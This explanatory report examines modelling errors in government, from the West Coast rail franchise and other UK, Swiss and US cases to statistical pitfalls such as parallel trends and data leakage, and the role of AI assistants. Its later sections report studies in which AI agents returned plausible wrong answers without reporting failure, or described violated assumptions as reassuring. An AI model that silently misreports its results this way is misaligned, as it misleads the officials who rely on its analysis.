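A rail analysis team developed the model, and its members appear to have believed that they were responsible only for the modelling, not for checking whether the results made sense. Neither investigation listed anyone's qualifications or identified who first mistook the results for cash figures, so the evidence does not establish that untrained officials were using a model they did not understand. The National Audit Office tried to check whether a recent reorganisation had put people with the right skills in the right posts, but could not, because the department kept no central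 record of staff skills and experience.

The inquiry found that the core project team was relatively junior and less experienced than the bidders' staff. Several senior people had left, and the department had cut its rail staff by 20% to 30% in the year to May 2011. It also did not hire outside general financial advisers, though it had used them on most earlier franchises. The accountants Grant Thornton had only a narrow assignment on franchise policy.

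Officials were also short of time. An earlier delay had used up the department's spare months, and Virgin's existing contract ran out in December 2012. That left about eight months between inviting bids and announcing a winner. The paper for the 27 June meeting went out with blank columns for the risk adjustments, and members saw the figures only when they met. When the investment committee asked for more information on why First had won, the project team had two days to provide it. The Transport Committee, in *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published* (2013), put much of the blame on ministers' policy, calling it irresponsible to attempt such an ambitious reform in haste on the country's most complex railway.

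Interviewees told the Laidlaw Inquiry about internal reviews of the model, but the inquiry found no documents describing them. It also found no record of a model audit, a formal examination that it would normally have expected. The department had no standard quality assurance for models used in procurement, and it added no checks when it began using this one for a new purpose.

In November 2011 a separate "hostile review", in which experts try to find fault with a plan, examined the contract terms but not the loan. In July 2012 the Major Projects Authority, a central government body, reviewed the competition for three days and gave it a green rating. This review was not meant to test any calculations, but the result reassured senior managers.

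There were plenty of warnings:

- In March 2012 a report from Grant Thornton suggested loans closer to the correct cash amounts. It also showed that if 2% of a bidder's forecast revenue was undeliverable, the loan might have to rise by at least £296 million. The auditors could not tell what the department had done with the report.
- Atkins raised concerns about the loans or the solvency test behind them on at least three occasions.
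- Within days of the 27 June meeting, the department's outside lawyers, Eversheds, questioned whether the guidance allowed the committee to use its discretion. They raised this with the project team leader and in-house lawyers, but the concern did not reach the senior committees or ministers.
- Virgin complained about its loan on 22 June, and not every member of the award committee knew about the letter when they met five days later.

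Some of these warnings were about fairness and the law, so acting on them might not have exposed the price error. Comparing Grant Thornton's figures with the model's results would have offered the best chance of finding it.

Virgin went to court on 28 August, the day before the department was due to sign the contract with First. The department hired the accountants PwC to help prepare its defence, and their work revealed the error in the model. The department cancelled the competition on 3 October.

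### The cost to taxpayers

By December 2012 the National Audit Office had counted £8.9 million in costs. Running the competition had cost £1.9 million, preparing for the court case £2.7 million and the reviews that followed £4.3 million. The total excluded refunds to the bidders, each of which had spent an estimated £10 million on its bid.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, put the direct cost at £50 million or more in *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013). Most of this was compensation to bidders. The committee blamed part of the loss on attempts to save money, such as the decision not to hire financial advisers. The £50 million excludes the cost of delayed investment in the line and any effect on the three other franchise competitions that the department paused. It is a total for the whole collapse, and no published figure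 separates the cost of the modelling errors from the cost of the decision by the department's contract award committee.

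## What do other government failures show?

Other government failures are easier to trace to a single fault than the rail franchise failure. Six have records detailed enough to compare, four from Britain and one each from Switzerland and the United States. A spreadsheet error by two academic economists is a useful contrast.

### Missing data and the wrong file

In autumn 2020 Public Health England, the agency that collected Covid-19 test results, passed each day's positive cases to NHS Test and Trace. The tracers asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. The agency processed the data in an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and any rows beyond that limit failed to transfer. As a result, 15,841 cases that should have reached the tracers between 25 September and 2 October arrived late, 15% to 20% of all cases in the period (Fetzer and Graeber,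 2020, *Does Contact Tracing Work?*). The agency discovered the problem overnight on 2 October. The infected people had still received their own results, but the tracers had not promptly traced an estimated 48,000 of their contacts.

Fetzer and Graeber used the accident to estimate what contact tracing achieves. Some of England's 315 local districts had many cases referred late and others had few, apparently by chance. Suppose two districts each had 100 new cases a week in mid-September, and then one had 40 late referrals and the other had five. If weekly cases then rose to 200 in the first district and 150 in the second, they would attribute the extra 50 to the 35 additional late referrals. Using data from all the districts to the end of October, they estimated 126,836 to 185,188 additional infections and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. The lower figures are 22.5% of the infections and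 30.6% of the deaths in the weeks after the error.

Districts where the epidemic was already speeding up may have had more cases to lose, so their later growth would look like harm from the error. To account for this, Fetzer and Graeber compared districts whose epidemics had followed similar paths before the error, adjusted for more than 50 local characteristics, and still found the effect. They advise against taking its size literally, because infections cross district boundaries and multiply. The lower estimate is eight extra infections for every late case, which is plausible only if many of those infections came through chains of transmission lasting weeks.

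Government scientists were also much more pessimistic about contact tracing. A report that the official advisory group endorsed on 21 September 2020 concluded that tracing was having only "a marginal impact on transmission". If so, a delay of about a week could hardly have caused a fifth of the infections that followed. The peer-reviewed version of the study, Fetzer and Graeber's *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), describes its evidence as close to that of a randomised trial. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rated a natural experiment on the tracing failure as high quality but found the overall evidence on tracing inconclusive. It also recorded that experiment as not suggesting an effect, which is hard to reconcile with Fetzer and Graeber's findings. The Excel error very probably caused infections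 and deaths, but the figure of 1,521 deaths is a statistical estimate, and nobody could identify which individual deaths the error caused.

The Department for Education lost data in 2023 even though professional analysts did the work. Each July the department publishes provisional funding rates for English schools. Beforehand, its analysts multiply each council's rate per pupil by its forecast number of pupils, add up the results and check that the total fits the national budget.

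That February the pupil forecast still listed Cumbria, a council the government was about to replace with two new ones. The analysts had already updated their R code to use the new councils instead of Cumbria, but the forecast did not include them, so the whole area's pupils were left out. This understated the cost of the plan by £370 million, or 0.62%, and the department announced funding rates it could not afford.

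The education secretary asked the accountant Peter Wyman to investigate, and his *Independent review to assess the error* (2023) found that the people supplying the forecast had clearly flagged that it used the old council. The analysts expected pupil numbers to fall that year anyway, so the low total did not alarm anyone. They ran the calculation twice, but both runs started from the same forecast, so the repeat did not help. Comparing the total number of pupils with a known correct figure would have exposed the gap. The department kept its most thorough checks for figures it was going to publish, which did not include the budget calculation.

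The wrong rates remained in place from July until October, when the department cut the planned rise in funding per pupil from 2.7% to 1.9%, as Schools Week reported. Schools had not yet received the money, because final allocations come out in December, but councils use the July figures to plan.

In 2015, the Home Office mixed up two data files when it proposed a new formula for sharing its grant among the 43 police forces of England and Wales. Data on the social make-up of each area decided nearly a third of the grant, according to The Independent's *Police cuts*. The data came from CACI, a company that classifies neighbourhoods mainly for retailers. Officials meant to use a measure called "urban adversity", based on the 2011 census, but used an older one, "hard pressed", based on the 2001 census. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Tuesday 1st March 2016* (2016), Keith Vaz, who chaired Parliament's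 Home Affairs Committee, told MPs that the department's top civil servant had blamed similar filenames.

The right file changed the results greatly for some forces. London's Metropolitan Police would lose £3 million instead of £184 million, Derbyshire would lose £7 million instead of gaining £20 million, and Sussex would gain £2 million instead of losing £10 million.

Andrew White, who ran the office of Devon and Cornwall's elected police commissioner, discovered the mistake. The office paid about £2,000 for CACI's data to understand the Home Office's figures, which did not add up. White wrote to the department on 2 November, five days after it published revised proposals. A senior official, Mary Calam, signed a reply confirming that the figures used the older measure, and later admitted she had not understood what this meant. The policing minister learned of the error on 6 November and halted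 the reform three days later.

The Home Office had expert help. Its permanent secretary, Mark Sedwill, said in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that police funding experts and a separate group of statisticians had worked on the formula, and that independent academics had reviewed it. But academics who review a formula may not learn which of two files an official has loaded.

Sedwill put the direct cost at little more than administration, because the department had not yet allocated any money. The Devon and Cornwall Police and Crime Commissioner (2015) claimed that halting the reform had saved the area £15 million in the following year. That figure compares the existing grant with a proposal still out for consultation, so it measures what the area stood to lose from the whole reform and is weak evidence of what the error cost.

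### A missing subtraction

Divorcing couples use Form E to tell the court what they own and owe. The Ministry of Justice's online version added up the figures automatically, but its formula did not subtract certain debts. Someone with £200,000 in assets and £50,000 in such debts would have seen net assets of £200,000 instead of £150,000.

The justice minister Shailesh Vara told Parliament in a statement, *Family Justice*, that the faulty formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015 (Vara, 2016). He did not explain why it disappeared and then came back. Somebody may have replaced a correct version of the form with an edited copy of an old one.

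Nicola Matheson-Durrant, a lay adviser whose client had run into difficulties, noticed the fault, according to AOL's *Divorce couples urged to check information after online form blunder* (2015). The ministry heard about it on 10 December and put up a corrected form four days later. Officials did not at first realise what the error meant for people who had already used the form, and Vara heard about it only on 16 December.

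Court staff then checked 36,527 cases and found the wrong total in 3,638. Of these, 1,403 were still in progress, so staff could warn the court, and the other 2,235 had closed. The ministry wrote to everyone involved in the closed cases and waived the fee for asking a court to look again. The same fault later turned up in a related form for claims involving children, where a search of 459 cases found three wrong totals, as Family Law reported in *Errors in old Form E1 version*.

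Nobody knows how many settlements the error changed. Couples fill in Form E early, and they often dispute or update the figures before a judge decides anything. By late January 2016 only 51 people had emailed the ministry about their own cases. That might mean few settlements were affected, or that most people didn't know they had reason to ask.

### Swiss pension forecasts

Switzerland's Federal Social Insurance Office (BSV) forecasts the cost of the state pension every year. In mid-May 2024 its staff began to suspect that the figures were too high, but the minister in charge did not hear about it for another two months (The Swiss Times, *Baume-Schneider considers personnel consequences after AHV miscalculation*, 2024). The office traced the problem to two formulas that gave implausibly high long-run spending. Staff found the formulas during checks and built two replacement models over the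 summer, according to the office's own account, *Interne Modelle zur Projektion der Ausgaben der AHV* (2024).

A government booklet for voters had put pension spending in 2033 at 71.5 billion francs. According to the yearbook Année Politique Suisse, the office first cut this to about 67.5 billion and then settled on about 69 billion. The original forecast was therefore about 2.5 billion francs too high, and the first correction about 1.5 billion too low.

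These are small percentages of total spending, but the political argument was about the deficit. Swissinfo reported that the first correction reduced the expected deficit in 2033 from over 7 billion francs to about 4 billion. A change of less than 6% in spending removed roughly two-fifths of the deficit, because the deficit was a small difference between two large totals.

Trade unions and left-wing parties argued that gloomy forecasts had misled voters in 2022, when a rise in women's retirement age passed with 50.5% of the vote (The Swiss Times, *Major uproar among parties and trade unions after AHV miscalculation*, 2024). The margin was so narrow that many factors, including the forecasts, could have decided the result. But there is no way to tell how many people voted because of the forecasts, and the pension system still faced a deficit after they were corrected.

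The interior ministry hired two lawyers, Häner and Brunner, to investigate, and they reported in *Korrektur der AHV-Finanzperspektiven durch das Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen* (2025). They found no actual mistakes in the formulas but concluded that the office had built them into the model without enough methodological care. This is closest to a method-data mismatch, since the program applied its formulas as written and still produced unreliable answers. IPE reported that the investigation found no breach of the duty of care. By then the office's director had announced his resignation.

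### The American tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, with rates that depended on each country's trade with the United States. The trade representative's office published its method in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a note by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Leaving out the signs, the formula was:

tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

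Here ε (epsilon) measures how much imports fall when import prices rise, and φ (phi) measures how much of a tariff feeds through into import prices. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they have no effect on the answer. If the United States buys $100 million of goods from a country and sells it $50 million, the formula gives 50%. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%, so this country would face a tariff of 25%.

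Two economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noticed that the note defines φ as the effect of tariffs on import prices but justifies the value of 0.25 with a study's finding about retail prices. An earlier version of that study, *Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store* by Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), found that Chinese exporters had barely lowered their dollar prices, so American importers paid most of the tariff, while prices in shops rose much less. AEI's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) gives the correct value for import prices as 0.945.

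With that value, ε × φ is 3.78, and every result shrinks to about a quarter of the original. Vietnam's tariff would fall from 46% to 12.2%, and Lesotho's from 50% to 13.2%. Most other countries would face the 10% minimum.

An anonymous White House official replied that the retail figure was the right one because shoppers choose between cars based on retail prices. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) quotes this reply and argues that it contradicts the government's own definition of φ. Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the study, agreed with the critics. Alberto Cavallo, another co-author, said instead that it was unclear whether the government had used the findings properly, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025).

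The retail argument could work, but only if ε changed too, because the government based ε on import prices and φ on retail prices. Suppose a 10% tariff raises import prices by 9.45% and retail prices by 2.5%. With an ε of 4, the rise in import prices cuts imports by about 38%. For the 2.5% rise in retail prices to cut imports by the same amount, ε would have to be about 15.

The official's second argument was better. The note had used an ε of 4 to be cautious, although some recent evidence pointed to 2, which would have doubled the tariffs. With an ε of 2 and a φ of 0.945, Vietnam's rate comes to about 24%. The overstatement could therefore be a factor of two instead of four, depending on the value of ε, which economists disagree about. *Tariffs Incidence*, a study from December 2025, found that almost all of the cost of that year's tariffs passed through to import prices, which supports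 the higher φ.

More fundamentally, the formula treats a country's trade surplus with the United States as a measure of its trade barriers, although supply chains, capital flows and geography also affect trade balances. Changing φ or ε would leave this assumption in place. The two parameters also cancel out, which suggests that officials may have chosen the simple ratio first and the parameters afterwards, although no published document shows this. If so, they might have responded to a correct φ by choosing a different ε.

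It is also unclear who did the work. The White House first credited its Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman said the formula came from someone else in the administration. Another adviser pointed to the trade representative, and the treasury secretary denied any involvement. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 (TIME, 2026) because the president had lacked the legal authority to impose them, and it did not rule on the arithmetic.

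### A spreadsheet error by experts

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had grown by an average of −0.1% a year. Politicians on both sides of the Atlantic cited the paper in support of spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the result, failed, and asked for the spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) published a corrected average of 2.2% in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*

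The famous spreadsheet error was a formula that averaged 15 countries instead of 20, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. It accounted for only about 0.3 points of the 2.3-percentage-point gap between the two averages. Nearly all of the rest came from two choices about data and weighting.

Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early post-war years for a few countries, and they gave each country equal weight however many years of high debt it had. For New Zealand, the paper used only one of five high-debt years, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted for one-seventh of the final average, as much as 19 years of British data. Over all five years, New Zealand's economy grew by an average of 2.6% a year. Using that figure instead raises the seven-country average by (2.6 + 7.6) ÷ 7, or about 1.5 points, which is five times the effect of the slip.

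Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the slip but defended the rest. They said that the missing years had not been ready when they wrote the paper, and that equal weights stop one country with a long spell of debt from dominating the average. The argument for equal weights is reasonable, but giving so much weight to a single year is hard to justify. They also pointed out that even in their critics' figures, growth averaged 2.2% above the 90% threshold, compared with 3.2% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP. These averages don't show whether debt slows growth or slow growth pushes up debt.

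Rogoff had been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, so lack of training cannot explain the error. The non-specialists were the politicians who quoted the result, and they had no practical way to check it until someone obtained the spreadsheet.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Kind of error | How it came to light | What was wrong as a result | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
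| Covid-19 cases, 2020 | Slip: rows lost at a file limit | The agency discovered it | 15,841 cases reached tracers late | Unnamed staff |
| School funding, 2023 | Slip: one area's pupils missing | After publication, finder unnamed | Plans £370 million over budget | Professional analysts |
| Police funding, 2015 | Slip: wrong data file | A police commissioner's office bought the data | Proposed grants for 43 forces | Funding experts and statisticians |
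| Divorce form, 2011–15 | Slip: debts not subtracted | A lay adviser's client had difficulties | Totals in 3,638 cases | Unnamed staff |
| Swiss pensions, 2024 | Method-data mismatch | The office's own checks | 2033 spending about 2.5 billion francs too high | The office that makes the forecasts |
| US tariffs, 2025 | Misreading of a study, disputed | Outside economists read the published method | Rates two to four times too high on the formula's own terms | Nobody has accepted authorship |
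| Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010 | Slip, plus disputed choices | A student obtained the spreadsheet | Average growth 2.3 points too low, about 0.3 from the slip | Expert economists |

Outsiders found at least four of the seven errors, and each of them had material they could check. White could buy the data, Herndon obtained the spreadsheet, and the trade representative's office had published its formula. Matheson-Durrant had a completed form whose figures did not add up to its stated total.

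### Why most errors never become known cases

Slips make up most of the table, but this does not prove that they are the most common kind of error in government. They may be more likely to become public, because a slip has a correct answer that a newspaper can print, while misreadings and selective reporting usually end in an argument about judgement, as the tariff dispute did. Suppose officials made 100 slips and 100 misreadings in a year, and a fifth of the slips became public but only a twentieth of the misreadings. A researcher would count 20 slips and five misreadings, and might conclude that slips were four times as common.

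Errors are also more likely to come out when they hurt somebody who can investigate. Devon and Cornwall stood to lose money under the police formula, so spending £2,000 on the data made sense. Derbyshire expected to gain £20 million and had much less reason to question the figures. If an error spreads a small loss over millions of taxpayers, or gives a department the answer it wanted, there may be nobody with both the motive and the information to find it.

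Departments rarely announce mistakes that they catch in time. The £800 million forecasting error that the National Audit Office found in one department's accounts is one of the few near misses that outsiders can read about. For the same reason, the table cannot show which checks work best. If a second analyst catches nine errors out of ten before publication, only the tenth can appear in the table, so the check will look ineffective.

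Four of the six government cases come from Britain, probably more because Britain examines its failures publicly than because it has more of them. Parliamentary committees question senior civil servants in public, ministers order independent reviews, and the government publishes many of the results in English. A country with a weak audit office and a timid press could make more errors without any of them appearing on this list. The cases therefore show how certain failures can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often they do.

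### How many cases involve non-specialists?

None of the six government cases clearly involves a non-specialist official building a model. Professional analysts did the school funding calculation. Statisticians and funding experts worked on the police formula, although it is unclear from the published evidence who loaded the wrong file. The Swiss forecasts came from the office that produces them every year. In the other three cases the builders are unknown. An official without statistical training could have made any of those errors, but so could an expert, as Reinhart and Rogoff's own error shows.

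Non-specialists appear in the record mostly as readers of other people's results. Calam signed a letter that conceded a serious error without grasping its significance. In the divorce case, officials fixed the formula promptly but did not think about the people who had already relied on it. More training in formulas would not obviously have helped in either case, because somebody had already pointed out the mistake.

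A count of zero is weak evidence that non-specialists' models are safe. All six calculations were large or public enough for someone to investigate after they went wrong. A policy adviser's costing of a small grant usually stays in a private folder, where the people it affects never see it. If the grant runs over budget, the department can blame unexpectedly high take-up, and nobody has much reason to check the costing.

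## Why can an analysis run without error and still be wrong?

The program behind the Swiss pension forecasts ran without an error message because software can check only whether a calculation is possible. A statistics package will return an error if a column contains words where the method needs numbers, or if there are too few rows. It cannot check how somebody collected the data, or what would have happened without a policy, because that information isn't in the file.

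Statistical methods depend on assumptions about those things. When the data don't meet the assumptions, the software gives no warning, and the user may notice only if the answer is impossible, like the insulation grant's take-up of 110%.

### Did the programme create jobs?

Officials often need to know whether a policy worked. One way to find out is difference-in-differences, which *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) ranks among the most widely used research designs in empirical economics. It takes the change in a group that had the policy and subtracts the change in a group that did not:

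effect = change in programme areas − change in comparison areas

Suppose a ministry starts a job-training programme in some areas at the start of year 4, and an official has the employment rate for each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme areas | 52% | 56% | 60% | 66% |
| Comparison areas | 58% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

Between years 3 and 4, employment rose by 6 points in the programme areas and by 2 points in the comparison areas. The method therefore gives an effect of 4 points.

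That answer is right only under the parallel trends assumption. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines this as the condition that, without the policy, average outcomes in the two groups would have followed parallel paths. Here it means that employment in the programme areas would have risen by 2 points, to 62%, without the programme. But it had risen by 4 points in each of the two previous years, 2 more than in the comparison areas. If employment had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached 64% without the programme, and the programme would have added only 2 points, half the estimate.

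But perhaps a new warehouse explains the earlier growth and had finished hiring by year 3. Growth in the programme areas would then have slowed without the programme, and the full 4 points could be real. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so data from earlier years can cast doubt on the assumption but cannot prove it. Researchers often run a statistical test for a difference in earlier trends. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* calls this practice fragile. With few areas or few years, the test can miss a real difference. Going ahead only when the test finds nothing also selects which cases get analysed, which can itself bias the results.

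### What the output leaves out

A typical program would print the estimate of 4 points with a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if there were no effect). None of these would show the official the earlier trend.

In another set of areas, employment might have risen in parallel over years 1 to 3, from 56% to 58% to 60% in the programme areas and from 58% to 60% to 62% in the comparison areas. The figures for years 3 and 4 would be the same as in the original case. If the official loads only those two years, the software receives identical data and prints identical results in both cases, but the 4-point estimate is fairly well supported only in the parallel one.

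A narrow confidence interval would not help either, because it describes how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. Data on ten times as many areas would give a narrower interval around 4, even if the true effect was 2.

Adding the earlier years can even make the estimate worse. A standard regression on all four years compares year 4 with the average of the first three, which is 56% in the programme areas and 60% in the comparison areas. The estimated effect becomes (66 − 56) − (64 − 60), or 6 points. The middle of the "before" period is now two years before year 4 instead of one, so the old trend adds 4 points to the estimate instead of 2. An official who assumed more data was safer would report a larger gain. A line chart of the four years would show the problem at once, but the official would have to think to draw one.

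### Testing a prediction on information it will not have

A similar mistake, called data leakage, can make a useless predictive model look excellent. Analysts usually set some cases aside, build the model on the rest, and then test how well it predicts the cases they set aside. Data leakage happens when development or testing uses information that would not be available to the model in real use.

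Suppose an official wants to predict which households will apply for the insulation grant. The file of past households has a column for the date of the installer's visit, which is blank for everyone who did not apply. A model that uses this column will score close to 100% in the test. For new households the column is always blank, so the model will predict that nobody applies. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study that made this kind of mistake by using prescriptions for blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure.

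Other forms of leakage are harder to see. The same person may appear in both the data used to build a model and the data used to test it, or analysts may build a model on 2020 data and then use it to "forecast" 2018. Leakage can also occur when analysts use the whole file to estimate missing values, because information from the test cases then gets into the data they build the model on.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found leakage in every paper they reviewed that made this claim, all of them in leading journals. One paper had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and a fourth had used predictors that stood in for the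 outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were in the data and code, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

Those researchers were specialists, and an official who builds a forecast with a drag-and-drop tool is unlikely to be better at avoiding leakage, although nobody seems to have measured this.

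The count of studies affected by leakage has changed since the 2022 preprint, which listed 329 papers in 17 fields. The journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), listed 294. By May 2024 a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on how much researchers check for leakage. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports that most of the fields are medical, probably because medical researchers check each other's work more, and that in many fields, researchers who search systematically find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

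Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers responded with a list of 32 recommended practices, described in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024). *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a code-editor add-on that automatically finds three forms of leakage and suggests corrections. It works on code notebooks, so it can't help an official who works from menus and has no code to inspect.

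### Choices hidden in the menus

The designers of a point-and-click tool have to make dozens of choices in advance that most users never see. For example, when data is missing, SPSS's linear regression by default drops every row that has a blank in any of the columns it uses.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 eligible households, 600 say they would apply for the insulation grant, which gives a take-up of 60% and a cost of £12 million. But 300 households left the income question blank, and only 138 of those would apply. When the official adds income to the analysis, the software drops all 300. Of the 700 that remain, 462 would apply, so take-up becomes 66% and the cost £13.2 million. The output includes the number of rows used, or figures from which to calculate it, but to notice the error the official has to know that the number should have been 1,000.

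Forecasting tools have their own defaults. Excel's Forecast Sheet fills gaps in a series by drawing a line between the neighbouring points, averages entries that share a date, and chooses the length of the seasonal cycle automatically. Users can change these settings in an options panel, but they can produce a forecast without opening it. People who write code also get such settings wrong. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes analyses of daily trading data that assumed a yearly cycle of 365 days, although a year has only about 252 trading days.

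Some tools also choose the model. They fit many candidates, test them all on the same cases and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose 20 models would each be right 70% of the time in real use, and the tool tests them on 100 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the winner will typically score about 78% by luck. The official sees 78% and has no reason to expect less. Reusing test cases to pick a winner is a form of leakage. Testing the winner on fresh cases would typically give a score of about 70%.

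The tool also needs a definition of "best". If 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags fraud is right 95% of the time. A tool that ranks models by accuracy may well choose it.

AI agents have hidden defaults too. The British research foundation Nesta asked an agent to estimate how different factors affected answers to a survey. The agent always reported effects for individuals when it worked in the programming language R, and effects for the whole population when it worked in Python. Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* attributes this to each language's most popular add-on packages. Both results were legitimate answers to different questions, but an official who had never heard of either language would not know there had been a choice.

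### Ashton's argument about AI

In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) of the University of Wisconsin makes the fullest argument that AI worsens these problems. The paper describes what happens when people ask an AI assistant to "run a diff-in-diff" on whatever data they have. They used to have to write code, which forced them to think at least a little about what the method required. The people at risk then were those who could run the method but not check its assumptions. Ashton argues that AI has extended the risk to anyone who can write a prompt.

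In one of her examples, 30 school districts adopt a reading programme in 2023. An assistant looks for a jump in test scores that year and finds a statistically significant one. But the state had also introduced a new test that year, with a different scale and pass mark, and that change caused the jump.

Ashton also argues that polished output makes weak evidence look more credible than it is, which she calls "confidence laundering". An analyst could give a board a plain table of average costs before and after a programme, and everyone would see that it was only a description. An assistant could take the same data and return a coefficient, a confidence interval, a chart and a paragraph reporting a significant reduction in costs. The evidence is no better, but the board is more likely to believe it. This can happen without any dishonesty, since the analyst usually believes the result too. Finally,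 Ashton is concerned that users can try one version of an analysis after another and leave no record of the ones they rejected.

Her paper presents an argument rather than measurements. The examples are composites she developed from her own experience and with AI assistance, and she has not tested her proposed remedy in the field. She plans a second study, in which language models will analyse datasets whose correct treatment is already known. Some of the research she cites is only loosely related to her argument. In one trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. They misjudged their own speed, but the trial did not test whether readers mistake a weak analysis for a strong one. A direct test would give readers the same weak evidence in plain and polished forms and compare how much they trusted each.

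The history is also more complicated than she suggests, because point-and-click tools had removed much of the barrier long before AI assistants arrived. Impressive presentation predates AI too, as Ashton acknowledges and the 500 scenarios in the West Coast papers show.

### Does AI make these errors more common?

Ashton claims that AI changes both the "frequency and invisibility" of method-data mismatch. The evidence is much better for invisibility than for frequency. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which an AI agent scored zero on data-analysis tests. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a failure.

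*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) examined 426 cause-and-effect analyses that AI models had written and that ran without error on artificial data. Of these, 66 (15.5%) failed. Forty gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference answer, and 26 gave no usable estimate. With a stricter limit of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers revised their scoring after seeing most of the results, which lowered the rate from 56.1%. In an earlier trial, models from two companies produced the same wrong answer, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so agreement between two AI systems is not much reassurance.

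An analysis can use a suitable method and still have errors in its research design. On 174 questions drawn from published research and textbooks, Sawarni and colleagues found that a leading model named the right general method in 81% of cases but specified the whole research design correctly in only 38%. The mistakes were in details such as which variables to control for.

Nesta came closest to testing the employment example on real work. It had an agent redo a difference-in-differences study in which its own analysts had concluded that core assumptions did not hold. The agent did not reach that conclusion in any run, even when its model and estimates nearly matched the analysts'. It raised concerns in some runs, but in most it described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive. Nesta first used Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no improvement with the newer Fable 5. This was one study by one organisation,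 and Nesta does not give the number of runs.

None of this shows that the errors have become more frequent, because none of these tests measured what non-specialists did before they had AI. Without an assistant, an official might not have used difference-in-differences, and might instead have looked only at the programme areas, seen employment rise from 60% to 66%, and credited the programme with all 6 points. If the true effect is 2 points, the assistant's estimate of 4 is wrong but closer. It is also likely to look more authoritative, so a minister may rely on it more.

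The number of wrong analyses can also rise while the share that are wrong falls. If a department's analysts run 20 evaluations a year and 10% have a serious mismatch, the department has two bad evaluations. If AI lets everyone else run evaluations too, and the total rises to 200 while the error rate halves to 5%, it has ten. Ashton's prediction is plausible in this sense. But nobody has counted evaluations by non-specialists, and officials in the early Copilot trials seldom used the tool for data analysis.

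### Can AI warn the user?

The same models can also detect problems that people miss. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, AI reviewers found code that ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity, and observations that had disappeared without warning. The human reviewers had raised neither problem.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues built an AI tool that checks whether a difference-in-differences study gives enough evidence for its assumptions (*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, 2026). They wrote an artificial study and planted 11 flaws in it, one at a time. The tool found eight, compared with two for a keyword search, and raised no false alarms about the original version. It did less well in a small trial on five published economics papers, where it gave a higher risk rating than human reviewers in 25 of 33 assessments. A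 non-specialist who gets a warning about almost everything will struggle to tell which warnings matter.

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model with and without Netflix's built-in checks. The task was to estimate how a new type of entertainment affected whether members kept their subscriptions. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a defensible method and wrote what the paper calls "a polished report". Inside Netflix's system, its estimate was 25% as large. People who try a new product first tend to be keen customers already, and the system's AI critic warned that there were too few comparable members among those who had and had not tried it. Nobody knows the true effect, and the smaller estimate covers a narrower group of members, so the comparison doesn't prove that the first answer was four times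 too high. Specialists had decided which checks to run and what the critic should look for, and a ministry would need people who could do the same.

The most recent evidence suggests that a warning alone may not be enough. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 LLMs to write prediction programs for public services, including a child-protection hotline. Hotline staff need to know how likely a child is to be referred again without help, but past records include many families who got help. Suppose 60 of 100 high-risk families would be referred again without help. If staff help 80 of the families and only 20% of those are referred again, the records will contain 28 new referrals, 16 from the families who got help and 12 from the 20 who didn't. A prediction model trained on all 100 families will put the risk at 28% instead of 60%, and may lead staff to leave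 alone the families who benefit most from help.

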